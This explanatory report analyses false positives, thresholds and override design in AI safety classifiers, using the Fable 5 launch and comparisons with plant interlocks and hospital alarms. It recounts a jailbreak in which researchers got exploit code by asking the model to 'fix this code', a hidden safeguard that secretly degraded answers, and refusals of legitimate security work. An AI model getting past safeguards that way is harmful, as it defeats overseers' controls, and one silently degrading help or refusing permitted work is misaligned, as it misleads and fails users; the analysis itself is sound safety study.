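# False-Positive Rates and Override Design for AI Safety Classifiers

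## The two errors of a safety device, and what an override is

A safety classifier is a model that scores a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, for danger and triggers an action when the score passes a threshold. The AI company Anthropic added one to Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, because the model's skill in biology, chemistry and hacking could help an attacker. In the first days after the release, researchers asked, "Can you survive ovarian cancer?" The classifier flagged the question, and the system sent it to an older, less capable model. The classifier did not flag "Does a lump mean cancer?", and Fable 5 answered it in full.

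In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) took both questions from a public collection of health searches, so no patient was waiting for a reply. They did not record the weaker model's answers. Still, hardly anyone would call the ovarian cancer question dangerous. It is a false positive, a harmless case that a safeguard treats as dangerous. For an AI request, the plainer name is a false block. The opposite error is a miss, or false negative, a dangerous case that the safeguard lets through.

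Shutdown devices in chemical plants and prescription-warning software in hospitals have made the same two errors for decades. People who install such a device have to decide how many false positives to tolerate and who, if anyone, may go ahead despite a block.

### Scores and thresholds

A classifier first produces a score, and someone has to decide which scores block a request. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a filter that gives each Gemini answer a severity score between 0.0 and 1.0 and sorts it into one of four levels: negligible, low, medium or high. A separate score measures how likely the answer is to be harmful, because a text can be unlikely to cause harm but very damaging if it does. Customers who build on Gemini choose the threshold from settings that include "block low and above" and "block medium and above". The first setting blocks an answer rated low, but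 the second allows it.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic describe a system that keeps estimating, while the model writes, how probable it is that the exchange contains harmful content, in their tests mostly about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It stops the answer as soon as that estimate crosses a threshold. In most of their experiments, they first set the threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measured how well it held up against attackers. For a first-stage screen, which uses little compute and only passes suspicious exchanges on to a better classifier, they instead set the threshold to catch the vast majority of known attacks and accepted the extra flags.

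Moving a threshold trades one error for the other because the scores of harmless and dangerous requests overlap. A student and a would-be poisoner can ask about the same toxin in nearly the same words. Any threshold will therefore block some harmless requests and allow some dangerous ones, and lowering it blocks more of both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the launch settings by this tradeoff. The company knowingly blocked a band of probably harmless requests, its "safety margin", and made the band much wider than in any earlier launch so that fewer harmful requests would get through.

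A better classifier can shrink both errors because it separates the two sets of scores more widely. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the retrained classifier caused about 85% fewer biology-related switches to a weaker model in testing and "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and on dual-use content, which is useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. The announcement gives no figure for the misses.

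The false-positive rate also depends on who decides what counts as harmless. Anthropic counts a false positive when the classifier fires on content outside its intended scope, and that scope includes dual-use virology, toxicology and molecular design. If the classifier blocks a toxicologist's honest question about snake venom, Anthropic may therefore count the block as correct, even though it is a false positive in the ordinary sense of the term. Two people can correctly calculate very different false-positive rates for the same classifier.

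### Ten million requests

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a classifier flags. The miss rate is the share of dangerous requests that it lets through. The base rate is the share of all requests that are dangerous, and it depends on who is asking, not on the classifier. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are dangerous.

Take 10 million requests, of which 10 are dangerous, and a classifier that catches 99% of the dangerous ones and flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. On average over many such batches, the counts come out like this:

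| | Dangerous | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.9 (correct blocks) | about 5,000 (false positives) | about 5,010 |
| Let through | 0.1 (misses) | about 9,994,990 (correct passes) | about 9,994,990 |
| All | 10 | 9,999,990 | 10,000,000 |

Reading down the columns, the classifier blocks 5,000 of 9,999,990 harmless requests, a false-positive rate of 0.05%, and misses 0.1 of 10 dangerous ones, a false-negative rate of 1%. The top row gives the precision: 9.9 of the 5,010 blocked requests are dangerous, or about 0.2%. The classifier blocks about 505 harmless requests for every dangerous one it stops.

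Only the 0.05% comes from a real system. Cunningham and colleagues measured it in a month-long trial on live traffic to an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their figure is the share of all queries, including harmful ones, that the system would refuse, while Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The difference hardly matters when dangerous requests are this rare, since the classifier in the table flags 0.0501% of all requests. Anthropic's first-generation system had a rate of 0.38%, which would mean about 38,000 false blocks in the same batch. The 10 dangerous requests and the 99% are assumptions, and they are much harder to check because missed requests are not flagged. Cunningham and colleagues tested for misses indirectly by having people attack the system. The attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000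 attempts, which helps show how much effort an attack takes but is not a miss rate on ordinary traffic.

The general formula makes it easier to see which number does the damage. Write *b* for the base rate, *c* for the share of dangerous requests caught and *f* for the false-positive rate. Then

precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

With *b* at one in a million, a classifier that caught every dangerous request would still have a precision of only 0.2%. For half of all blocks to be correct, *f* would have to fall to about 0.0001%, roughly 500 times lower than in the example. The same classifier, unchanged, would reach a precision of about 66% if 10,000 of the 10 million requests were dangerous. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks, concluding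 that under reasonable assumptions the false alarm rate is the limiting factor.

Blocks can be justified even when precision is low. That depends on how much more harm a miss does than a false block, and on how many more dangerous requests a lower threshold would stop for each extra false block. Suppose a lower threshold raised the catch rate from 99% to 99.9% and the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.5%. The classifier would block 45,000 more harmless requests and stop, on average, 0.09 more dangerous ones, which is half a million extra false blocks for each extra dangerous request stopped. That may be justified if a miss could help someone start an epidemic, but it looks absurd if the worst outcome is clumsy malware that other tools would also write.

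A classifier's error rates also depend on whether they are measured per request, per session or per user, so one figure can't stand in for another. At a false-positive rate of 0.05% per request, a person who sends 1,000 harmless requests a month would have a 39% chance of at least one false block that month if the blocks fell at random. In practice, false blocks are concentrated among people whose work involves many suspicious-looking words. Misses also accumulate over repeated attempts. An attacker who faces a 1% miss rate and makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

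### Interlocks, spurious trips and alarms

Plant engineers use the same table with different terms. An interlock stops a machine or process automatically when it detects a dangerous condition. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) glossary entry *Interlock* gives the example of a switch that prevents equipment from operating when a hazard exists. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) defines a spurious trip as an activation with no demand, meaning that the device shut something down when no hazard was present. Operators also call this a nuisance trip. The opposite error is a dangerous failure, in which the device does not act when a hazard is present.

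Hardware involves the same trade-off as a threshold. Ye gives the example of a pipeline with two shutdown valves in series. Either valve alone can stop the flow, so the protection fails only if both stay open in an emergency. But either valve can also close by accident, so accidental stoppages are twice as frequent as with a single valve. An engineer can instead require two sensors to agree before a shutdown. Accidental trips then become rare, but one dead sensor is enough to prevent a necessary shutdown.

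Spurious trips and a classifier's false blocks are only partly comparable. Ye's spurious trips come from components that fail, and engineers count them per unit of time. A working classifier still produces false blocks because some requests are ambiguous, and its error rate is a share of requests. Comparing a rate of 0.05% with one false trip a year therefore requires knowing how many requests arrive and how much harm each stoppage does. Engineering standards class the faults behind spurious trips as "safe failures", but the trips can create new dangers in a plant. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) lists stress on equipment and hazards during the restart alongside lost production.

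An alarm only warns, and a person has to act on it. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, credits the simpler kind of safety alarm with cutting a risk by a factor of up to ten, assuming the operator takes the right action. Some AI filters have a comparable setting. Microsoft lets approved customers choose "annotate only", which labels content without blocking it. Hospital software uses both soft stops, which are warnings the user can dismiss, and hard stops, which are blocks the user can't dismiss.

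### Ways past a safeguard

The vocabulary for getting past a safeguard is less settled. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, gives "override, bypass, inhibit" a single definition: a facility to change or prevent the normal operation of the safety system. The Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary* groups seven such words together, including "defeat" and "muting". That may be good enough for a plant, but it obscures how much protection is removed and for how long, which is most of what a designer needs to know.

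An override, in the narrower sense, is a permitted way to proceed in a particular case despite a block or warning. For example, a doctor sees an allergy warning, knows that this patient has taken the drug before without trouble, and prescribes it anyway. The software still checks the next prescription.

A bypass switches the protective function off for a time, with or without permission, leaving whatever happens in that time unchecked. Plants often need one during startup, when conditions that would normally mean trouble are expected. Process Safety Beacon's *An Interlock bypass bites again*, a safety bulletin for plant workers, calls for time limits long enough to start the unit but too short for an incident to happen. It also calls for every bypass to be recorded in the logbook and discussed at shift handover.

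A standing exemption loosens the safeguard in advance for a particular person or organisation and applies to every request they make. Microsoft lets only approved customers turn off its content filters entirely. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail to act. It also gets a request through, but without permission.

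By these definitions, a Fable user whose message is blocked has no override. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists three options: edit the message and retry, send it to the less capable model, or switch back to Fable, where the same check may fire again. None of these lets the user send the blocked message to Fable despite the check.

One reason is that an operator who overrides a refinery interlock normally wants to avoid an explosion as much as anyone, whereas the person asking to override a classifier may be the attacker it is meant to stop. In the example of 10 million requests, an override open to everyone would release the 5,000 harmless requests that were flagged and nearly all of the ten dangerous ones. A human reviewer could tell some of them apart, but would have to read about 5,010 flagged requests to find the ten. An exemption avoids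 this work by checking the person once, but depends on that check being reliable.

People hold four views on how to handle these error rates. Some accept many false blocks where a miss could be catastrophic. Others hold that false alarms must stay rare or the safeguard will fail in use. A third group focuses on better design, which can reduce both errors together. A fourth would set different limits for users whose identity and purpose have been verified.

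## The case for a wide safety margin

People who accept many false blocks argue that a miss can be far worse than a false block, because it could lead to an epidemic rather than a few wasted minutes. If so, even a slight suspicion may justify blocking a request, and a short calculation shows how slight it can be.

### The threshold rule

Let *p* be the probability that a particular request is dangerous, given everything the classifier can see. Let C_false be the cost of a false block and C_miss the cost of a miss. Blocking the request does damage only if it was harmless, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − *p*) × C_false. Answering does damage only if the request was dangerous, so the expected cost of answering is *p* × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when

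*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false

and collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss and a false positive are equally bad, the threshold is one half, and the system should block whatever is more likely dangerous than not. If a miss is 99 times worse, the threshold falls to 1%. If it is a million times worse, the threshold is 1 in 1,000,001, so the system should block anything with a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous.

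That threshold is extreme. In the earlier example, ten of 10 million requests were dangerous, which is one in a million. If answering a dangerous request is a million times worse than blocking a harmless one, a request the classifier can't distinguish from the average is already at the threshold, and the model should answer only requests that look safer than average. The lower threshold in that example would also be justified, even though it wrongly blocked half a million more requests for each extra dangerous one it stopped. About two in a million of the extra requests it caught were dangerous, which is above the one-in-a-million limit.

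Nobody knows C_miss or C_false, however. C_miss is the harm of a catastrophe, such as an epidemic, multiplied by the chance that this one answer causes it. That chance is small, because most people who ask a dangerous question never manage an attack, and some who do could have found the answer elsewhere. Informed people can disagree about it by a factor of a thousand. C_false varies too. Someone curious about yeast loses a few minutes, while an engineer whose coding tool stops halfway through a repair may lose an afternoon. The table uses invented figures, with 1 standing for a few wasted minutes.

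| Cost of a false block | Cost of a miss | Block when the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,001 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,001 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |

The threshold in the last row is about 90,000 times higher than in the first, though both are calculated correctly. Someone who believes the first row would block nearly anything that touches on biology, while someone who believes the last would block only requests that look distinctly suspicious.

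### Launching with almost all biology blocked

Anthropic's reasoning for Claude Fable 5 was similar, although it did not quantify either side of the tradeoff in its announcements. On 9 June 2026, the company released the same underlying model to everyone as Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers as Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

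Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it no longer trusted a narrow filter because well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research and the models had become better at real scientific work. One test came from gene therapy, which uses harmless viruses to carry genes into cells. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Without specific training for the task, they outperformed specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and a classifier that sees only the question has little evidence of the user's intent. Vaccine research has the same problem, since making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against.

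Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August, it said the alternative was to hold the model back for "weeks or months" while it refined the filter. It had accepted the false blocks because misuse in biology could be catastrophic and because everyone outside biology could use the model in the meantime.

This argument is stronger than the threshold rule alone. The rule compares blocking a biologist's question with answering it, whereas Anthropic was comparing a launch that blocked the biologist with a later launch that would have left everyone without Fable 5 in June. Compared with the later launch, the biologist loses almost nothing and other users gain a great deal. But the argument holds only for as long as the delay would have lasted. After that, a more precise filter could have been ready, so each further false block needs another justification.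 Anthropic announced a narrower biology filter on 7 August, about two months after the launch and within the delay it had described.

Anthropic also made blocks less disruptive by sending flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, and notifying the user. It described this arrangement, called fallback, as "a far better experience than an outright refusal". In its early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved fallback.

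### What the margin is for

Anthropic explained the launch settings with a diagram that arranges requests in a row from benign through ambiguous to harmful. The classifier blocks everything beyond a boundary, which Anthropic deliberately places among the benign requests. The benign requests between the boundary and the ambiguous ones make up the safety margin. Because of this margin, a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get an answer. A second row shows Fable 5's wider margin.

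The margin partly makes up for the classifier's mistakes, since some dangerous requests look milder than they are. It also guards against people who make them look milder on purpose. Anthropic's diagram of jailbreaks shows three cases. A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifier, but the request is still inside the margin, so the answer is probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

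An attacker might disguise a request just enough to move it a short way along the row. If the boundary sits right next to the dangerous material, the disguised request can get that material. With a wide margin, it gets only more of the harmless band. The threshold rule takes *p* as given, but an attacker chooses wording that lowers the classifier's estimate of *p*, which is a reason to set the boundary lower than the rule suggests. This argument does not show that the margin has stopped real attacks, which is harder to establish.

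### Four kinds of cyber request

Hacking is harder to categorize than the diagram suggests, because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. After Fable 5 returned from a suspension in July, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber classifiers were meant to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, writing malware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data out of a network | Block everything |
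| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block "a large fraction" as a safety margin |
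| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

Anthropic sorts requests largely by whether attackers or defenders gain more from the answer. Its prohibited category includes some techniques that defenders regularly use, such as evading detection software, because they can do so much harm and often appear in real attacks. Even a perfect classifier would therefore block requests from some honest professionals. In the high-risk category, legitimate and criminal requests can have identical wording and differ only in who is asking and with what authority. That can't be determined from the request text, so Anthropic also runs verification programmes.

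The two middle categories divide the search for software flaws according to what other models can do. This matters for C_miss because an answer that anyone can get from another tool helps an attacker very little. Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used logging software, as an example. On its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, a jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would count as serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. C_miss can therefore fall while the request and the answer stay the same, and a boundary that was reasonable at launch may be too strict a few months later.

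### An export ban and four revisions

The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Fable 5's release. According to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick notified Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Friday 12 June. The order barred customers outside the United States and foreign nationals inside it from using the models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

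The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the technique amounted to telling the model to "fix this code."

People disagreed sharply about how bad this miss was. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she called the government's response "way out of line" with the findings and argued that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would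 ask.

Anthropic had a strong interest in getting its model back on the market, but its comparison with other models is the right kind of evidence. If a small, older model gives the same answer, C_miss for that answer is close to zero. Moussouris's argument also implies a higher C_false, because a defender who can't get help leaves flaws open that an attacker may find later. In cybersecurity, a false block can contribute to the harm the classifier is supposed to prevent, which makes a million-to-one ratio of C_miss to C_false hard to defend.

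Even so, Anthropic trained a new, stricter classifier, which blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had described the behaviour it was now blocking as routine defensive work. Blocking it makes little sense as protection against attackers, but makes good sense if another such report could cause every user to lose access to the model for nearly three weeks. A company's C_miss includes what a government may do in response to a miss, which can be far out of proportion to the harm the miss does to the public.

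The next three changes loosened the restrictions. The August update let Fable 5 help with lab results, symptoms, biology lessons and more clinical work. Requests for professional biology research still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

With Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, Anthropic relaxed some of its cybersecurity restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, explains that anyone could now use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Anthropic still blocked searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the form in which software runs, because attackers usually lack a product's source code. It also continued to block penetration testing and exploit writing. According to the technology site tbreak, Anthropic reported around 60% fewer cyber interventions per session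 in Claude Code, its programming tool, than with Fable 5.

Yet the *System Card* also reports that Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" because the new model was better at hacking. The comparison is apparently with Opus 5, whose safeguards fired less often. Anthropic made two separate decisions. It became more permissive about which activities to block, but it treated the model's growing skill as a reason to block more of the harmless material around those activities.

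Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that it produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing, with cyber blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. The model still blocked penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research, and Anthropic described the safeguards as equally robust. If they are, many of the earlier false blocks were due to a crude classifier rather than to the severity of the harms it was meant to prevent.

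### If any fear is large enough

A weakness of this rule is that C_miss has no upper limit. As the feared harm grows, the threshold approaches zero. Someone who fears human extinction could then justify blocking a question about bread yeast, because nobody can prove that the chance of danger is below one in a trillion. The problem closely resembles what philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger gets your wallet by threatening a harm so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the money.

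Defenders of a wide margin can answer that a false block does little harm when there is a fallback. The user still gets an answer, so C_false is only the difference in quality between Fable's answer and the Opus model's, plus some annoyance. For a simple health question, that difference may be close to nothing. The total loss is also limited, because even if the classifier flagged every request, users would still have Opus 4.8, which many were using the day before Fable 5 came out.

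This is a good answer to the complaint that a wide margin does too much damage, but it doesn't determine how wide the margin should be. In the formula, a smaller C_false lowers the threshold, so making each false block less harmful justifies a larger number of false blocks.

The formula does provide a stopping point if the fallback model is counted on both sides. A harmless user loses only what Fable's answer would have added to the Opus model's. In the same way, sending a dangerous user to Opus prevents only the extra harm that Fable's answer would have made possible. The rule becomes

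*p* > value lost / (value lost + harm avoided)

Blocking a request prevents no harm if the weaker model or a textbook would have given an attacker the same help, however terrible the attack. There is therefore no reason to block a question about bread yeast, for example. Falling back to the weaker model works best when an honest user would hardly notice the difference but an attacker would. It helps a virologist much less, because the virologist may need exactly the skill that an attacker needs.

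The case then depends on evidence of how much the stronger model adds. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes detailed reviews of new AI models, quotes results from a later exercise in which teams worked with Mythos 5.2 on hard scientific problems. Of the 16 participants who worked on a problem involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of the higher danger level but complained that Anthropic had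 not made clear what result would have reached it.

These findings support concern about expert-level biology, but not blocking a school lesson on cells. They also don't provide a figure for C_miss, so the width of the margin still depends largely on judgement.

The harm from a false block varies a good deal, so the claim that it is small also needs checking. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing their scores shows how much the safeguards lower performance. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), the software blogger paddo points to a gap of 5.1 points between them on Terminal-Bench, which tests work done through a computer's command line. Cyber safeguards had caused the loss on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. The gap may also widen over time. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company still sent flagged cyber requests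 to Opus 4.8 in November, although it had already released Opus 5.5.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, lists smaller costs:

- After a block, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back.
- The checks cover files, search results and stored memories as well as the user's message, so text that the user never wrote can trigger a block.
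- Anthropic charges for some blocked biology requests even when Fable has produced no output, and then charges separately for the Opus answer.
- Developers who build on the model have to set up fallback themselves. Until they do, a flagged request simply stops.

Fallback also does little harm only if users know about it. At launch, Fable 5 had another safeguard that reduced the quality of its help with developing advanced AI models without notifying the user. Someone working on a harmless project could have spent days on poor answers without knowing why. After what the programmer Simon Willison called "a huge outcry", Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden measure with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

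Finally, the formula gives a user's fiftieth false block the same weight as the first, but people who are often blocked by mistake may start to look for alternatives. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

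## The case for keeping false alarms rare

People who want false alarms kept rare argue that too many false positives weaken the protection, so a more sensitive safeguard can stop fewer accidents or attacks. They therefore reject the threshold rule's assumption that a safeguard stops the same share of dangerous cases however often it interrupts.

An alarm protects people only if someone responds to it. Let *c* again be the share of dangerous cases that the alarm detects, and let *h* be the share of alarms that people act on. If people can't tell true alarms from false ones, they act on *c* × *h* of the dangerous cases. With an alarm that detects 90% of dangerous cases and a response rate of 95%, they act on about 86%. If engineers make the alarm sensitive enough to detect 99%, but the extra false alarms cut the response rate to 50%, people act on only about half. These figures are invented,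 and the argument depends on how steeply *h* falls in practice as false alarms increase.

### Warnings that nobody believes

This loss of belief is usually called the cry-wolf effect, after the fable and Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry-Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms*. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called excessive trust in a machine "misuse" and neglect of a useful one "disuse", and false alarms are a common cause of disuse.

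Designers often cause the false alarms themselves. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a "fail-safe approach" in almost all safety-related workplaces, where designers set the threshold very low to avoid misses. The alarm then goes off at the slightest deviation, and most alarms are false. As a result, operators respond more slowly or not at all.

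*Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* cites studies of hospital wards that counted 96 to 350 alarms per bed per day, of which 80% to 99.4% were false or required no action. At the upper end, an alarm sounded at each bed about every four minutes. The paper notes that, for the patient, a true alarm that no clinician notices is no different from a dangerous miss. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites a computer security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about two to 13 a day, were real attacks.

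Bad alerts can also make people distrust good ones. When clinics in Oregon introduced new prompts about heart medication, some staff already distrusted every alert in their records software because earlier, unrelated ones had been wrong. "It's not about the tool, it's about the culture history," a nurse said in *Cardiovascular care guideline implementation in community health centers in Oregon*. Other staff relied on the alerts more as they found them more accurate, so the damage is not always permanent. But adding one noisy alert may reduce *h* for all the others.

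### Compliance and reliance

"Trust" in an alarm covers two responses, which Meyer separates in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is relaxing when it is silent. For example, a cockpit light might warn of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. A pilot who complies with the warning deals with the ice when the light comes on, and one who relies on it doesn't keep checking for ice while the light is off.

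A sensible person would decide whether to act on an alarm based on how likely danger is when it sounds (the alarm's precision), and whether to relax based on how likely danger is when it is silent. The earlier example of 10 million requests, ten of them dangerous, shows how false alarms and missed dangers affect these probabilities.

| | Chance of danger after a flag | Chance of danger after no flag |
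|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.20% | 1 in 100 million |
| Ten times the false-positive rate | 0.02% | 1 in 100 million |
| Ten times the miss rate | 0.18% | 1 in 10 million |

Extra false positives make a flag much less informative but hardly change what people can infer when there is no flag. They therefore reduce compliance, meaning people's willingness to act on a flag. Extra misses mainly make the absence of a flag less informative, which reduces reliance, or people's willingness to assume that nothing is wrong when no flag appears. A person who responds less to an alarm with many false positives may therefore be reasoning correctly, and telling staff to take every alarm seriously won't change the share of alarms that are correct.

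In practice, people's two responses are less separate than this. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports an experiment in which false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses appeared to reduce only reliance. If that holds generally, false alarms do more damage than the table suggests, because people who stop believing the alarm also start checking everything themselves and have less attention for their other work.

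### When stopping is dangerous

An automatic shutdown doesn't depend on operators believing an alarm, but a spurious trip stresses equipment and exposes the plant to the hazards of a restart. Because some interlocks are bypassed during startup, the plant may also have less protection than usual until it is running steadily again.

Making an interlock more sensitive can reduce the protection it gives if restarting after a false trip is itself dangerous. Suppose, using invented figures, that a dangerous condition arises ten times in 1,000 years and an interlock catches 90% of cases, preventing nine accidents. It also trips falsely twice a year, and one restart in 1,000 leads to an equally bad accident, so the false trips cause two accidents and the interlock prevents seven on balance. Engineers then lower the trip point, and the interlock catches 99% of cases but trips falsely five times a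 year. It now prevents 9.9 accidents and causes five, so the net number prevented falls to 4.9.

The number of false alarms a system can tolerate depends on how much harm each interruption does. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) compares lift doors with Auto GCAS, a system that takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground. A lift door that reopens for no reason does little harm, since people can nearly always take the stairs. Interrupting a flight is far more serious, so the designers of Auto GCAS had to keep false alarms very rare.

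A chatbot with a fallback model is more like the lift, while an AI agent that stops halfway through changing a live computer system is more like the plant. However, the complaints about Claude mostly describe lost work rather than accidents.

### Defenders who go elsewhere

For security practitioners, the most pressing objection to false blocks is that they stop protective work. In spring 2026, a practitioner writing for the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) was analyzing a worm that had hijacked a release of Bitwarden's command-line password tool. The worm searched infected machines for login tokens to AI coding tools, including Claude Code. The practitioner asked Claude Code to help read the script the worm ran on installation, and Claude Code refused.

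In July, Anthropic classed reverse-engineering malware as a benign use of Fable 5, but in the autumn it still listed malware analysis among the tasks its classifiers might interrupt for people outside its verification programme. It said everyone could use its models to find vulnerabilities in their own source code.

techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards*, a November 2026 blog post, describes how a product engineer asked Claude Code for easy security improvements to their own product. Claude Code found a problem that needed a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer could have applied for an exemption but objected to waiting several days and handing over an identity document. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the result.

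The flaw got fixed, so the block did no lasting harm to the product. It didn't prevent anything either, and the work moved to a model outside Anthropic's safeguards and monitoring. Attackers can switch models too. The researcher Tim Becker argued in a PiunikaWeb report (2026) that serious attackers run their own models anyway and would not reveal an undiscovered flaw by asking a public service to exploit it. If so, the blocks mainly affect defenders. But Becker's argument is about sophisticated attackers, and a block could make a real difference against less skilled ones, who may depend on the strongest public model.

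Switching to another tool can bring new risks. O'Connor (2026), in *SANS Threat Analysis Rundown in Review*, a discussion for security professionals, warns that employers who ban AI outright may drive staff to personal accounts and unapproved models that the organisation cannot see. Staff whose approved tool keeps refusing requests have much the same incentive. O'Connor also notes that open-weight Chinese models have their own restrictions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. An attacker could plant such material in malware so that a defender's model refuses to analyse it.

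### The complaints about Opus 4.7 and Fable 5

Users were already complaining about blocks before Fable 5. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a stricter classifier in April 2026. According to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, Claude Code users filed more than 30 reports that month about blocks on apparently harmless content, and complaints had risen steeply since October 2025. The blocked material included cybersecurity lab exercises, computational work on the structure of biological molecules, and prompts in Russian. Some users had an approved exemption for security work, but the system failed to recognise it when they connected through the API.

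Cursor, which makes a code editor, told a blocked customer in the forum thread *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy* that it was seeing "a lot of false positives on legit code". It suggested switching to another model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Fable 5 drew more prominent critics within a day of its release in June. *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reports complaints from two security veterans. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM, said Fable 5 rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. Matt Suiche said a request to write secure code was enough to trigger the switch to a weaker model. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reports complaints from two scientists. The immunologist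 Derya Unutmaz said the classifier flagged the word "cancer", and Mike Famulare, who models infectious diseases at the Gates Foundation, reported a switch in a session where the only input was "hello!". Anthropic acknowledged to Claburn that it had made the safeguards too stringent.

None of this gives a false-positive rate. People rarely report requests that went through, and nobody outside the company knows how many requests there were. Claburn cites an estimate of 18 to 30 million users. If one in a thousand of 18 million users had a single false block, 18,000 people would have reason to complain. Anthropic says the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure includes correct blocks.

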